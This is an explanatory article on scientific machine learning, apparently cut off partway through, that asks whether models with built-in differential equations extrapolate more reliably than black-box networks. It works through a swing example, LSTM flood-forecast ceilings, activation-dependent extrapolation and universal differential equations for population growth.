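# Do Learned Models With Built-In Differential Equations Extrapolate More Reliably Than Black-Box Networks?

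## What does it mean to build a differential equation into a learned model?

A differential equation specifies how fast each quantity in a system changes, given the system's present state. Physicists, engineers and biologists have long used such equations to predict orbits, epidemics and the passage of drugs through the body. A newer approach does without such equations and fits a neural network, a very flexible mathematical function, to records of past behaviour. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes models built from known laws as rich in established knowledge but sometimes incomplete or too computationally demanding to run, and machine-learned models as flexible but liable to "behave unpredictably outside their training distribution".

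In a hybrid model, researchers write down the scientifically established part of the differential equation, and a neural network learns the rest from data. They hope the written part will keep predictions sensible when conditions fall outside the range of the data.

### A swing, its equation and a solver

A child's swing is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two numbers describe it at any instant: the angle θ between the ropes and the vertical, and the speed ω at which that angle changes. Together they make up the *state*. For a weight on a light string, the textbook case that Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, use as their worked example, the rules are:

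dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ + τ/(m l²)

The left-hand sides are rates of change. On the right, g is the strength of gravity, l the length of the ropes, m the child's mass and τ the turning force of any push. Length and mass are *parameters*, which have a physical meaning and stay constant during the ride. A push from outside is *forcing*, and it is also an *intervention* when somebody chooses it. The whole right-hand side, which gives the rate of change at every state, is the *vector field*. The vector field and the starting state, called the *initial condition*, determine the rest of the motion. This is a *mechanistic model*, meaning that its equations describe how the parts of a system act on one another.

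A *numerical solver* calculates motion from rates of change. The simplest, Euler's method, moves forward in small steps and treats the rate as constant during each one. For example, a swing with ropes of 2.45 metres has a g/l of about 4. If it is released from rest at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), ω initially changes at a rate of −4 × sin 0.5, or −1.92. After a tenth of a second, ω is −0.192 radians per second and the angle is still 0.5. After two tenths, ω is −0.384 and the angle is 0.481. One swing there and back takes just over thirty steps. Crude steps add their own error, which modern solvers monitor and limit by adjusting how they step.

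A real swing slows down, and no rope length or mass makes the unpushed equation above reproduce that. The equation is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process. The *discrepancy* is the difference between the true process and the best-fitting version of the equation. Misspecification depends only on an equation's predictions, so an equation can describe the wrong physical system without being misspecified. For example, Meir and colleagues also consider data from a solid rod swinging about its end, with the equation for a weight on a string as the model's starting knowledge. The two equations have the same form, so for any one rod some string length and mass reproduce the motion exactly, although the fitted values no longer mean what their names suggest.

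### Putting a network in the equation

A neural network passes numbers through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the mismatch between the network's output and the data. With enough recordings of the swing, a network can learn to predict the angle and speed one second later from the present angle and speed. Such a network is called a *black-box network* because it has no built-in description of gravity or ropes.

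Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, instead use a network as the right-hand side of the equation. The network takes in the state and returns its rates of change, and a standard solver uses these to step the state forward in time. To calculate how each weight affected the final error during training, they solve a second differential equation backwards in time. The idea came from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, just as an Euler step adds a correction to the current state.

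A *neural ODE* (for "ordinary differential equation") has no built-in physics, though its name may suggest otherwise. The network learns the whole vector field, and the differential equation specifies no physical law. The equation does require change to be continuous and, if time is not among the network's inputs, each state to have exactly one future. As Chen and colleagues point out, one can then run the motion arbitrarily far forwards or backwards, but this does not guarantee that the predicted motion is correct that far out.

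A modeller who knows only part of the equation can write the rate of change as a known part plus a learned part. For the swing, gravity would be the known part, and a network would learn the air drag and the friction at the pivot. *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls equations with learned terms *universal differential equations* (UDEs). In its opening example, a scientist modelling predators and prey knows how fast the prey breed, assumes that predators die at a constant rate per head, and uses networks to learn how encounters between the two affect each population.

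### Where the known part can sit

Adding a learned term is one option of several.

| Where the structure sits | On the swing | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty in the training loss | A network outputs the angle at each moment, and training penalises paths that break the equation | Physics-informed neural network (PINN) |
| A conservation law in the architecture | A network outputs an energy, and the motion follows from it by a rule that keeps energy constant | Hamiltonian or Lagrangian network |
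| Known terms beside a learned term | Gravity stands in the equation and a network adds friction | Universal differential equation |
| A mechanistic model whose parameters a network supplies | A network estimates the rope length from a few seconds of motion, and the equation does the rest | Serial hybrid model |
| A physical solver with learned small-scale processes | A solver computes the air flow on a grid, and a network supplies the eddies too small for the grid | Learned parameterisation |
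| An equation chosen from a library of terms | Regression picks sin θ from a list of sines, powers and products | Sparse equation discovery (SINDy) |

Surveys tend to rank these by strength. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) ranks the plain neural ODE weakest, the PINN in the middle and a solver with the exact governing equations strongest. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a penalty only encourages a law, because fitting the data can outweigh it, while a law built into the architecture holds by construction and does more damage if it is wrong. The swing loses energy to the air, for example, so a network that can only conserve energy will predict that the swing never stops. For anything that exchanges heat or liquid with its surroundings, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a balance equation, which counts what enters and leaves, instead of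 requiring the total to stay constant.

The ranking leaves out which inputs the known part governs, and this matters more for extrapolation. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024) give a small example in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*. For a system with three inputs and one output y, a black-box network has to learn y = f(x₁, x₂, x₃) from tests that vary all three inputs. If theory supplies the effect of x₃, the model becomes y = x₃/(x₃ + p) × f(x₁, x₂), where p is a parameter. In this simple case, the number of experiments needed drops from eight to four, and the model can predict at untested values of x₃. This doesn't extend to x₁ and x₂, which still go through the network. Even for x₃, predictions hold only until some other physical mechanism takes over.

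For the same reason, Schweidtmann and colleagues doubt the design in which a complete mechanistic model makes a prediction and a network adds a correction. Outside the training range, there is usually no reason to expect the correction to be right. In robotics, *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) similarly cautions that any guarantees may cover only the analytical part of a hybrid model.

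A hybrid model can extrapolate poorly even where its equation holds, if a network estimates the equation's parameters. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, studied hybrids in which one network estimates a system's parameters, such as a pendulum's natural frequency, from a brief observation. The known equation then predicts the rest of the motion, with a learned term for the friction it leaves out. The equation is valid for any frequency, but the hybrids failed on frequencies outside the training range because the estimating network had not been trained on them. The researchers used the hybrid itself to simulate pendulums with new frequencies and retrained the estimator on those. This works only if the learned friction term is also right at the new frequencies, which they call a strong assumption.

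### Thirty years of hybrids

Hybrid models predate the current wave of deep learning. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of microbes that operators feed during the run. They kept the known equations and used a neural network to estimate the process parameters they could not measure. They reported that the hybrid model interpolated and extrapolated "much more accurately" than a standard network and needed fewer training examples. Control engineers were developing a similar approach called *grey-box* modelling. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, cite a 1993 paper by Herbert Tulleken, and *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling and Optimizing Chemical Processes* (2021) cites Bohlin, who wrote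 a book on the subject. Chemical engineers continued to work on hybrid models for two decades, and Schweidtmann and colleagues complain that other fields either overlooked the work or dismissed it as "simply combining some models". Neural ODEs in 2018, PINNs in 2019 and then UDEs brought in machine-learning researchers, along with new names and much better software. By 2026 some of the effort had moved to tools and proofs. *The Neural Compiler* (2026) turns written formulas into frozen network modules that fit inside larger models, and *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) analyses the error when a network supplies an unknown time-varying term in an otherwise known equation.

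### Ways of leaving the data

*Extrapolation* is prediction for conditions that the training data do not cover. A model can extrapolate in time, for example by training on the first ten seconds of a swing ride and predicting the next minute. Because each predicted state is computed from the previous one, even a minor structural error can build up until the predicted path is far from the true one, as Meir and colleagues warn. A model can also extrapolate to a starting state outside the recordings, such as a running start, or to a changed system, such as a swing with longer ropes (a new parameter value) or in a steady wind (new forcing).

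Data can look complete and still not determine what happens at larger magnitudes. Suppose every recorded ride stays within 10 degrees. In that range θ and sin θ differ by at most about half a percent, so ordinary measurements will not distinguish a model that uses θ from one that uses sin θ. At 90 degrees, the model that uses θ gives a pull 57 percent too strong. A model's predictions there depend on its *inductive bias*, meaning what it assumes, through its form or its training, when the data are consistent with several answers.

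The effects of interventions are harder still to predict. Someone choosing a push, or a dose of anaesthetic, often wants to know about a choice unlike those on record. In the swing example, the mass drops out of the equation when there is no push, so no recording of free swings, however long, can reveal it, as Meir and colleagues note. Even a modeller with the right equation cannot predict what a given push will do until someone weighs the child or tries a push.

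A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) compared two hybrids on a simulated pendulum with extra forces. Both combined a library of candidate terms with a network, and one also penalised the network for duplicating what the library could express. On paths like those in training, the penalised hybrid's error was about twelve times the other's. For pendulums with altered parameters, its error, now measured on the rates of change, was about four hundred times smaller than the other's. Past the end of the training period, it was nearly forty times smaller. From new starting states, both had errors near 1, about what a model that always predicted zero would score, because the errors are relative to the squared size of the true signal. The penalised hybrid's advantage shrank quickly once the measurements contained noise.

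In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give each method twelve scores, including separate ones for parameter values between and beyond those used in training. Short forecasts have to match the true path, but long ones have to match only its statistics, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until the exact path can't be predicted. On one of the two test systems, a recurrent network had the best average, 64.5 out of 100, but scored only 60 for parameters beyond the training range. A reservoir computer, a fixed random network in which training adjusts only the output layer, averaged 54.9 but scored 99.97 for parameters beyond that range. Neither model contains an equation of the system, so extrapolating well on one test doesn't prove that a model has built-in physics.

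### What "reliable" can mean

The plainest meaning of reliable extrapolation is small error in new conditions. People often report the *generalisation gap* instead, which is the accuracy a model loses between conditions like those in training and new ones. A model can have a small gap even if it is inaccurate in both. Suppose Model A predicts the swing's angle to within 1 degree in familiar conditions and 3 degrees in new ones, while Model B is off by 5 degrees in familiar conditions and 5.5 in new ones. B's gap is half a degree and A's is two, but B is the worse model in both conditions.

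Reliable can also mean that a model's error grows slowly and in a known direction. Friction only removes energy, so the frictionless swing equation always overestimates how high an unpushed swing will go. An engineer can use that prediction as an upper limit in a design. A network might have a smaller error on average, but it gives no such limit if nobody can tell whether its predictions will be too high or too low.

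In a third sense, a model is reliable if it signals when its predictions should not be trusted. Building in an equation does not guarantee this. The frictionless equation gives an equally neat curve for a swing with a rusted pivot. King recommends that a learned model used in place of a computationally demanding simulation should flag predictions outside its training data, so that the full simulation can check them. Samadi and Schuppert built a warning of this kind, though for a network of yes-or-no modules with known wiring and not for a differential equation. Sixteen combinations of signals could reach the network's final module, and they withheld one, two, four or six of them from training. Accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 percent on the combinations the model had seen, but fell to 35, 35, 56 and 49 percent respectively on the withheld ones, where guessing would get 50 percent. The warning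 score requires only a record of what the training data covered, so it was available before any new case arrived. It rose steadily from 0.25 to 0.95 as more combinations were withheld. The score measured how much was missing from training, not how wrong the model would be, since accuracy on the withheld cases was lower with one combination missing than with six.

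## What does an unconstrained network predict outside its training range?

A trained network is a fixed formula, so it gives an output for any input, including inputs far from its training data. The data affect that output only through the weights. The output also depends on the architecture, especially the *activation*, the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. For the most common activations, the network's behaviour far outside the training range is simple enough to work out by hand.

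### Straight lines and plateaus

A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Suppose the network's input starts at the origin, where every input is zero, and moves away in a fixed direction. The weighted sum in each first-layer unit then changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero at most once. After that, the unit's output either stays at zero or changes at a constant rate. Once this is true of every first-layer unit, the same argument applies to the second layer, and then to each later layer. Far enough from the origin, the network's output therefore follows a straight line along that direction, though the slope can differ between directions.

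We can't tell from this argument how far outside the training range a network's predictions become linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this usually happens very close to the data. They proved that in an idealised network, infinitely wide with one hidden layer, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. Every fit was nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.99.

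The air drag on a swing grows roughly with the square of its speed. In units where the drag at speed v is v², a network trained on speeds up to 2 is trained on drags up to 4, and the slope of the drag curve at speed 2 is 4. If the network's predictions continue in a straight line at that slope, it predicts a drag of 20 at speed 6, where the true value is 36.

ReLU networks can therefore extrapolate only functions that are nearly straight along each direction. In the experiments, they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well only when the training data surrounded the origin. If some inputs had only one sign in training, or one input stayed at a single value, the errors outside the training range were much larger. A network needs more varied data than linear regression because it can also fit many nonlinear functions.

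Other activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent (*tanh*), are bounded. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. As the input moves away from the data, each first-layer sum grows without limit in magnitude (unless that direction doesn't affect it), so the unit settles near 1 or −1 and the network's output levels off. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh-shaped target if the training range was wide enough, but not the other targets they tried. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic with two layers but failed with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

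### The ceiling of an LSTM

Hydrologists often predict river flow with a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which reads a sequence such as a year of daily weather and carries a memory forward from day to day. Each of its units updates as follows:

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

Here c is the memory cell, and g is the new content, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the day's weather and the network's previous output. Three *gates*, each between 0 and 1, control the flow of information. The forget gate f sets how much old memory stays, the input gate i how much new content enters, and the output gate o how much the unit passes on as its hidden value h. In the usual design, one linear layer turns the hidden values into a prediction:

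y_t = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n h_n

Since o is at most 1 and tanh lies between −1 and 1, every h also lies between −1 and 1. A unit with weight w can therefore add at most |w| to the prediction, which cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|. With a bias b of 0.5 and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the limit is 4. Training can raise the limit by enlarging the weights, but after training it stays fixed, however much rain the model is given as input. Hydrologists had already encountered this limit in tests on floods in the United States.

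### Artificial storms over Switzerland

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested what this means for extreme floods. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 units, on ten years of daily records from 196 Swiss catchments (areas of land that drain into a river). They divided each day's volume of flow by the catchment's area to get a depth in millimetres, which can be compared directly with rainfall.

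For comparison, they trained a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional rainfall model. The rainfall model tracks the water in a series of stores, each releasing water in proportion to how much it holds.

The plain LSTM was more accurate than the hybrid on ordinary test data, with a median score of 0.84 against 0.79. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTM was also slightly more accurate on the 201 days of very heavy rain that the researchers then altered.

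They replaced the rain on those days with *design storms*, statistical estimates of the heaviest rain to expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years, which engineers use to plan infrastructure. The average ceiling of the five LSTMs was 73 mm a day, but the highest flow they predicted was 60 mm, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. The Swiss record for a whole year is 4,173 mm of rain. When the researchers tried 1,000 mm a day for three and five days, the predicted flow still did not exceed 60 mm.

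Both limits are well inside the range of the training data, where the largest flow was 183 mm, from a flood in August 2005. The training records contain 66 days above 73 mm, and the LSTMs trained on each of them twenty times. But those days made up only about 0.01 percent of the records, so fitting them may not have been worth losing accuracy on ordinary days. Baste and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with noisy measurements and the choice of loss function, but could not separate the causes.

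In the three catchments that produced the most runoff, the 300-year storm brought 39 percent more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTMs' predicted flow rose by only 6 percent, and the hybrid's by 51 percent. The LSTMs in effect predicted that a smaller share of the rain would reach the river as storms got heavier. Hydrologists usually expect the opposite, because saturated ground can't absorb more water.

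Saturation of the memory cells, the most obvious explanation, does not seem to fully explain this behavior. If c is already large, more rain barely changes tanh(c), but at Magliaso-Ponte at most 48 of the 64 cells were within 10 percent of their limit in both the 50-year and the 300-year one-day storms. Even 1,000 mm of rain in one day did not bring all the cells close to their limit.

The update equation helps explain this. Because i and g are bounded, one day can add at most 1 to a memory cell, however hard it rains. A cell that starts from zero can reach a tanh of only 0.76, well short of the limit. Baste and colleagues examined the gates and found that the network did not store most one-day storms in memory. Either the input gate kept the new rain out or the forget gate discarded most of what was already there. Storms spread over three days filled more of the cells. At another site, Pollegio-Campagna,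 the number of filled cells for the 50-year storm rose from 32 to 51. They therefore blame the gates more than the cells, at least for short storms.

They also tried to raise the limits with larger networks and more data, adding 531 catchments in the United States:

| Units | Training data | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest prediction for a design storm | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
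| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Both changes helped, but the highest prediction stayed far below the largest flow in training. A loss function that gave extra weight to the worst error raised the prediction at Magliaso-Ponte only from 60 to 63, and overall accuracy fell. A newer LSTM design with exponential gates lowered the prediction to 52. Baste and colleagues still think better training could solve the problem, since nothing prevents the weights from growing during training, but they have not yet shown that it does.

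The hybrid's network also saturated during the storms, but this did less harm because the network only set parameters, while the rain went straight into the water balance. The predicted flow kept rising roughly in proportion to the rain, up to 144 mm. That response is more plausible, but the storms never happened, so there is no measured flow to check it against. If saturated ground does increase the share of rain that runs off, even a proportional response is too weak.

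The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers changed rainfall without changing temperature or sunshine, and they fed rainfall from single weather stations to models trained on catchment averages. Neither weakness affects the ceiling, which depends only on the weights. The flattening varied by catchment. Where little rain reached the river, predictions stayed well below the ceiling, and the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid.

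### Guarantees for very smooth functions

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove in *Into the Danger Zone* that stable extrapolation is possible for some functions over a substantial distance, so a black-box network need not fail as soon as it leaves its training data. The usual guarantees bound the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the distance between the two sets of data. More training data doesn't shrink that penalty, so these guarantees are of little use when the distance is large.

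The new guarantees cover *holomorphic* functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex numbers. The values of such a function on one small interval determine it everywhere it extends. In practice, small errors in the data can grow enormously during extrapolation, so the difficulty is limiting this growth.

In the theorem, each training input lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs come from a larger box. If the function is smooth enough for the size of the box, the largest error anywhere in the box shrinks roughly as m^(1−1/p), where m is the number of training examples and p is a number between 0 and 1. When p is one half, doubling the data roughly halves the error. The rate holds even if every test point lies outside the training range. A smaller p makes the error shrink faster, but both a smaller p and a larger box require a smoother function.

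How far outside the training range a fit converges depends on the function. One of the test functions has 32 inputs, and its first factor is proportional to 1/(x₁ + 3), which diverges at x₁ = −3. For a box with equal sides, the theory guarantees convergence up to about 1.34, 34 percent beyond the training range. In the experiments, polynomial fits still improved with more data at 1.6 and 1.8. If the function depends increasingly smoothly on some inputs, the box can be much longer in those directions.

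These results show what is possible under strong conditions. The proof uses handcrafted tanh networks that imitate polynomials. Their hidden weights can take only certain values, and the designer must know the size of the test box in advance. Adcock and colleagues also found similar behaviour in ordinary tanh networks, though extrapolation slowed learning. For a function that models an electrical circuit, ten times more data cut the error by a factor of about 2.5 within the training range, but only about 1.5 in a box 30 percent larger.

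The theory is consistent with the straight lines and plateaus because it applies to a fixed box as the amount of data grows. With enough data, a tanh network can follow the curve to the edge of that box before it levels off. Xu and colleagues instead studied what a trained network does as inputs move farther outside the training range.

Smoothness is often a reasonable assumption for models of physical systems. The solutions of many differential equations depend holomorphically on their parameters, so a black-box network could learn to predict a modest distance beyond the parameter values it has seen. But a river's response may have a kink at the point where the ground becomes saturated, and then the guarantee, which assumes smoothness, doesn't apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover extrapolation in time.

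### The choice of inputs

Changing a network's inputs can also improve extrapolation. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then added an input for each pair of objects, the mass of one multiplied by the separation vector and divided by the cube of the distance. The network could already calculate this quantity from its other inputs, but supplying it directly left only a nearly linear function to learn, and extrapolation improved.

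Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a more extreme example. They trained a tanh network to predict sin x from x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 155.9 percent of the average size of the true values, so always predicting zero would have been more accurate. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3 percent on the same test range. Within the training range, both networks had an error of 0.3 percent.

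The example is a little unfair, since one of the inputs is the answer, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. The pair (sin x, cos x) marks a point on a circle, and values of x between π and 3π land on the same circle as the training data, so the second network's inputs never leave the training range. Choosing those inputs assumes that the function repeats.

The training data can't confirm such an assumption. One ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1 percent of the sine between −π and π but diverges rapidly outside that range. If that polynomial were the true function, the network with periodic inputs would be wrong by 99.8 percent. Aguilar and colleagues prove a general limit for two candidate functions that differ by a typical amount ε within the training range. With n measurements and noise of size σ, any method of choosing between the two will, for at least one of them, be right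 with probability at most Φ(√n ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and a difference one tenth the size of the noise, this limit is 69 percent. Related impossibility results exist for dynamical systems.

Pretraining can build in an assumption that nobody chose. TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on many kinds of time series, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9 percent and no special inputs. Given data from the polynomial instead, it again produced something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8 percent. A tendency to continue waves is useful for many series, but it isn't knowledge of the process behind a particular one. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* reports that large pretrained models of this kind forecast well at short range but struggle to beat even simple baselines at long range.

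A network can also extrapolate badly when its inputs are well chosen. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and on logarithmic scales the relation is a plane. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then predicted the periods of 481 planets farther out. A network with raw inputs was off by 79 percent. With logarithmic inputs, linear regression was off by 3.8 percent, but a network was still off by 60.9 percent because nothing forced it to continue the plane beyond the training range.

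Periodic inputs that are only partly right can even increase the error outside the training range. In a test with four interacting periodic variables, using periodic inputs for only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599 outside that range, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs. In another version, all the inputs were periodic but their frequency was 10 percent off. This model fitted data within the training range slightly better than one with the exact frequency, but its error outside the range was about thirty times larger.

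A modeller can catch some of these mistakes by setting aside test data from just beyond the training range. In 300 trials with the sine, this check selected the periodic inputs every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on data from within the range, selected them in 81 percent of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The check works only if data are available beyond the range and the candidate models' predictions already differ there.

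Black-box extrapolation can thus be predictable and still wrong. Anyone with the weights of the Swiss LSTMs could have calculated their ceilings before running them on any storm data. They could then have treated any prediction near 60 mm as a warning that the true flow might be much higher, but they could not have worked out from the weights how much higher.

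## What changes when part of the equation is known?

In its simplest form, a universal differential equation (UDE) is

dx/dt = f_known(x, θ) + NN(x)

Here x is the state, θ stands for the physical parameters in the known part, and NN is the network. The network can be added to the known part, as it is here, or it can multiply a known term or replace one factor inside it.

A known term such as gravity should improve extrapolation because it has the same form at every state, so it needs no data to be right at states that nobody has observed. The review *Modelling collective cell migration in a data-rich age* (2025) lists reliable extrapolation among the key advantages of UDEs over purely data-driven networks, though it warns that sparse data may leave the fitting problem without a well-defined answer. But the learned term is still a network, and the data constrain it only at the states they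 cover. Beyond those states, its activation function determines how it continues. Unless errors cancel, a UDE's prediction in a new regime is right only if both the known and learned terms are right there.

### Training through a solver

The network in a UDE has to supply a quantity that usually nobody has measured. SciML's *Automatically Discover Missing Physics by Embedding Machine Learning into Differential Equations*, a tutorial from the open-source project that maintains much of the UDE software, uses rabbits (x) and wolves (y) as its example. The modeller knows how fast rabbits breed and how fast hungry wolves die, but not what happens when the two meet:

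dx/dt = 1.3x + NN₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −1.8y + NN₂(x, y)

The data are noisy counts of both animals at 21 times. They contain no record of how many rabbits the wolves ate, so there is no target for the network's output. Instead, a solver runs the whole equation from the first count, using the network's current weights, and computes both populations at all 21 times. The loss is the average squared difference between these results and the counts. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and runs the solver again. In the tutorial, the loss falls from about 241,000 after 50 rounds to 0.62 after 5,000, and a second optimiser then refines the result.

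This procedure avoids estimating rates of change from noisy data, and it can work when some states are unmeasured. But the data constrain only the sum of the two terms. Suppose the rabbits' birth rate also has to be fitted. If training raises it by 0.1 and lowers the network's output by 0.1x, the equation stays the same, so measuring the populations can't show which version is right.

A common remedy is to penalise the size of the network's output, so that the known term accounts for as much of the data as it can. This doesn't always work. Persson, Fabrini and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations*, fitted a predator-prey UDE with unknown birth and death rates. One standard training method, multiple shooting, cuts the data into short windows and fits them separately. It drove both rates towards zero, so the network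 had to learn nearly all the dynamics, as in a neural ODE. A new method that gradually merges the windows gave typical rates of 1.0 and 1.45, compared with true values of 1.3 and 1.8.

### A population that levels off

A small example shows what a known term does and doesn't contribute. Suppose a population follows the *logistic* law:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/100)

The first part, x, is births. The rest, −x²/100, is losses from crowding, which stop growth at 100. The population starts at 1 at time 0, passes 20 at about time 3.2 and reaches 99.6 at time 10. A modeller has perfect data only up to x = 20 and wants to forecast the population at time 10.

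| Model | Its equation above x = 20 | Forecast for time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True process | dx/dt = x(1 − x/100) | 99.6 |
| Black-box rectified network | dx/dt = 0.6x + 4 | about 1,560 |
| UDE with births known and losses learned by a rectified network | dx/dt = 0.6x + 4 | about 1,560 |
| Logistic law with fitted parameters | dx/dt = x(1 − x/100) | 99.6 |
| Gompertz law matched to the growth rates at x = 1 and x = 20 | dx/dt = 0.063x ln(6,000,000/x) | about 1,530 |
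| Exponential growth at rate 0.9 | dx/dt = 0.9x | about 8,100 |

The black-box network fits the data perfectly. At x = 20 the population grows by 16 per unit of time, and the growth curve has a slope of 0.6. A rectified network continues in a straight line outside its training range, so above 20 it predicts a growth rate of 16 + 0.6(x − 20), or 0.6x + 4, and the predicted population grows without limit.

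The UDE already contains the births, so its network has to learn only the losses. At x = 20 these are −4, with a slope of −0.4, so the network extrapolates along the line 4 − 0.4x. Adding the births, x, gives 0.6x + 4, which is the same equation as the black-box network's. The known term therefore doesn't change the forecast, even though it is correct at every population size. The same happens whenever the known term is a straight line and the network extrapolates the learned term as one, because the two add up to the line that a black-box network would have extrapolated. A curved known term would have changed the forecast.

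A bounded activation can make the UDE much worse than the black box. Suppose both networks use tanh and level off exactly at the edge of the data. The black-box network then predicts constant growth of 16, which gives a population of about 129 at time 10. In the UDE, losses stay at 4 while births keep rising with the population, so the forecast is about 14,200. The black box does well here only by luck, since its population also never stops growing. Still, the example shows that a correct term can make a forecast worse if the term that should balance it is missing.

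The modeller can also put the network in a different part of the equation. Suppose the equation is dx/dt = x × NN(x), which assumes only that growth is the population times a rate per head that depends on crowding. The network then has to learn the straight line 1 − x/100. A rectified network that has fitted this line perfectly continues it correctly, and the forecast is 99.6. This UDE contains less information than the one with the births filled in, since it has no birth rate, but its network has to learn a kind of function that such networks extrapolate well. The black-box network with a gravity input improved for the same reason.

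Researchers have built UDEs of this multiplying kind for tumours. Tumour growth often follows the *Gompertz* law, dV/dt = aV ln(K/V), where V is the tumour's volume, a sets the speed of growth and K is the volume at which growth stops. *Adaptive tumor growth forecasting via neural & universal ODEs* (2025) keeps the factor V but replaces both a and the logarithm with networks. This allows for tumours that depart from the law. It also removes K from the equation, so the networks alone determine whether growth stops and at what volume.

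Supplying a whole law carries a different risk, as the Gompertz row of the table shows. Under the Gompertz law, the growth rate per head falls with the logarithm of the population rather than with the population itself. The true rates per head are 0.99 at x = 1 and 0.80 at x = 20. Fitting the law to those two values gives a = 0.063 and a ceiling of about 6 million. Everything in this model has a biological meaning, but its forecast is about as wrong as the rectified network's. Between the two fitted points, its growth rate per head is at most about 7 percent too low. Accurate measurements would reveal that error, but noisy ones might not. Exponential growth is easier to reject because the growth rate per head visibly falls in the data.

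Even with the right law, extrapolation depends on accurate parameters. Suppose the modeller has chosen the logistic law but measures the growth rate per head at x = 20 as 0.85 instead of 0.80. The fitted ceiling rises from 100 to about 135. With a measurement of 0.75, it falls to about 79. A 6 percent error at the edge of the data makes the ceiling 35 percent too high or 21 percent too low because the ceiling lies so far beyond the data. These errors are much smaller than those from a wrong law or a free network, and the modeller can calculate their likely size from the measurement noise.

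Rackauckas, who led the work on UDEs, summarizes the idea behind them as P + D ≥ K in *Scientific Machine Learning*, a post on his blog Stochastic Lifestyle. Prior knowledge P and data D must together supply the knowledge K that a problem requires. This inequality explains well why UDEs often need less data, but it is less helpful for extrapolation because it treats knowledge as one quantity. In the growth example, the birth rate counts as knowledge, but the forecast depends on crowding.

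Knowing the birth term does help if the birth rate changes. Suppose a disease halves the birth rate but leaves the crowding losses as they were. The modeller replaces x with 0.5x in the UDE and keeps the trained network. The UDE then correctly predicts a population of 10 at time 5. Its predictions stay correct until the population passes 20, at about time 7. At time 10 it predicts 41, while the true population is 38. The black-box network has no birth rate to change, so it still predicts 71 at time 5. Stochastic Lifestyle gives a similar example with a substance that spreads through space. If the model contains the rate of spreading as a separate number, the modeller can change that number without retraining the network.

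### From a learned term to a formula

A modeller can try to replace the trained network with a formula, whose form then determines the predictions beyond the data. The usual method is *sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, or SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015). It assumes that only a few terms in the equation matter, which is true of many physical systems.

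SINDy begins with a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy, y² and sin x. It calculates every candidate at every measured state, then fits coefficients so that the weighted sum of the candidates matches the measured rates of change. An ordinary regression would give nearly every candidate some small weight. To keep only a few terms, SINDy either penalizes the total size of the coefficients or repeatedly removes the smallest ones and refits the rest.

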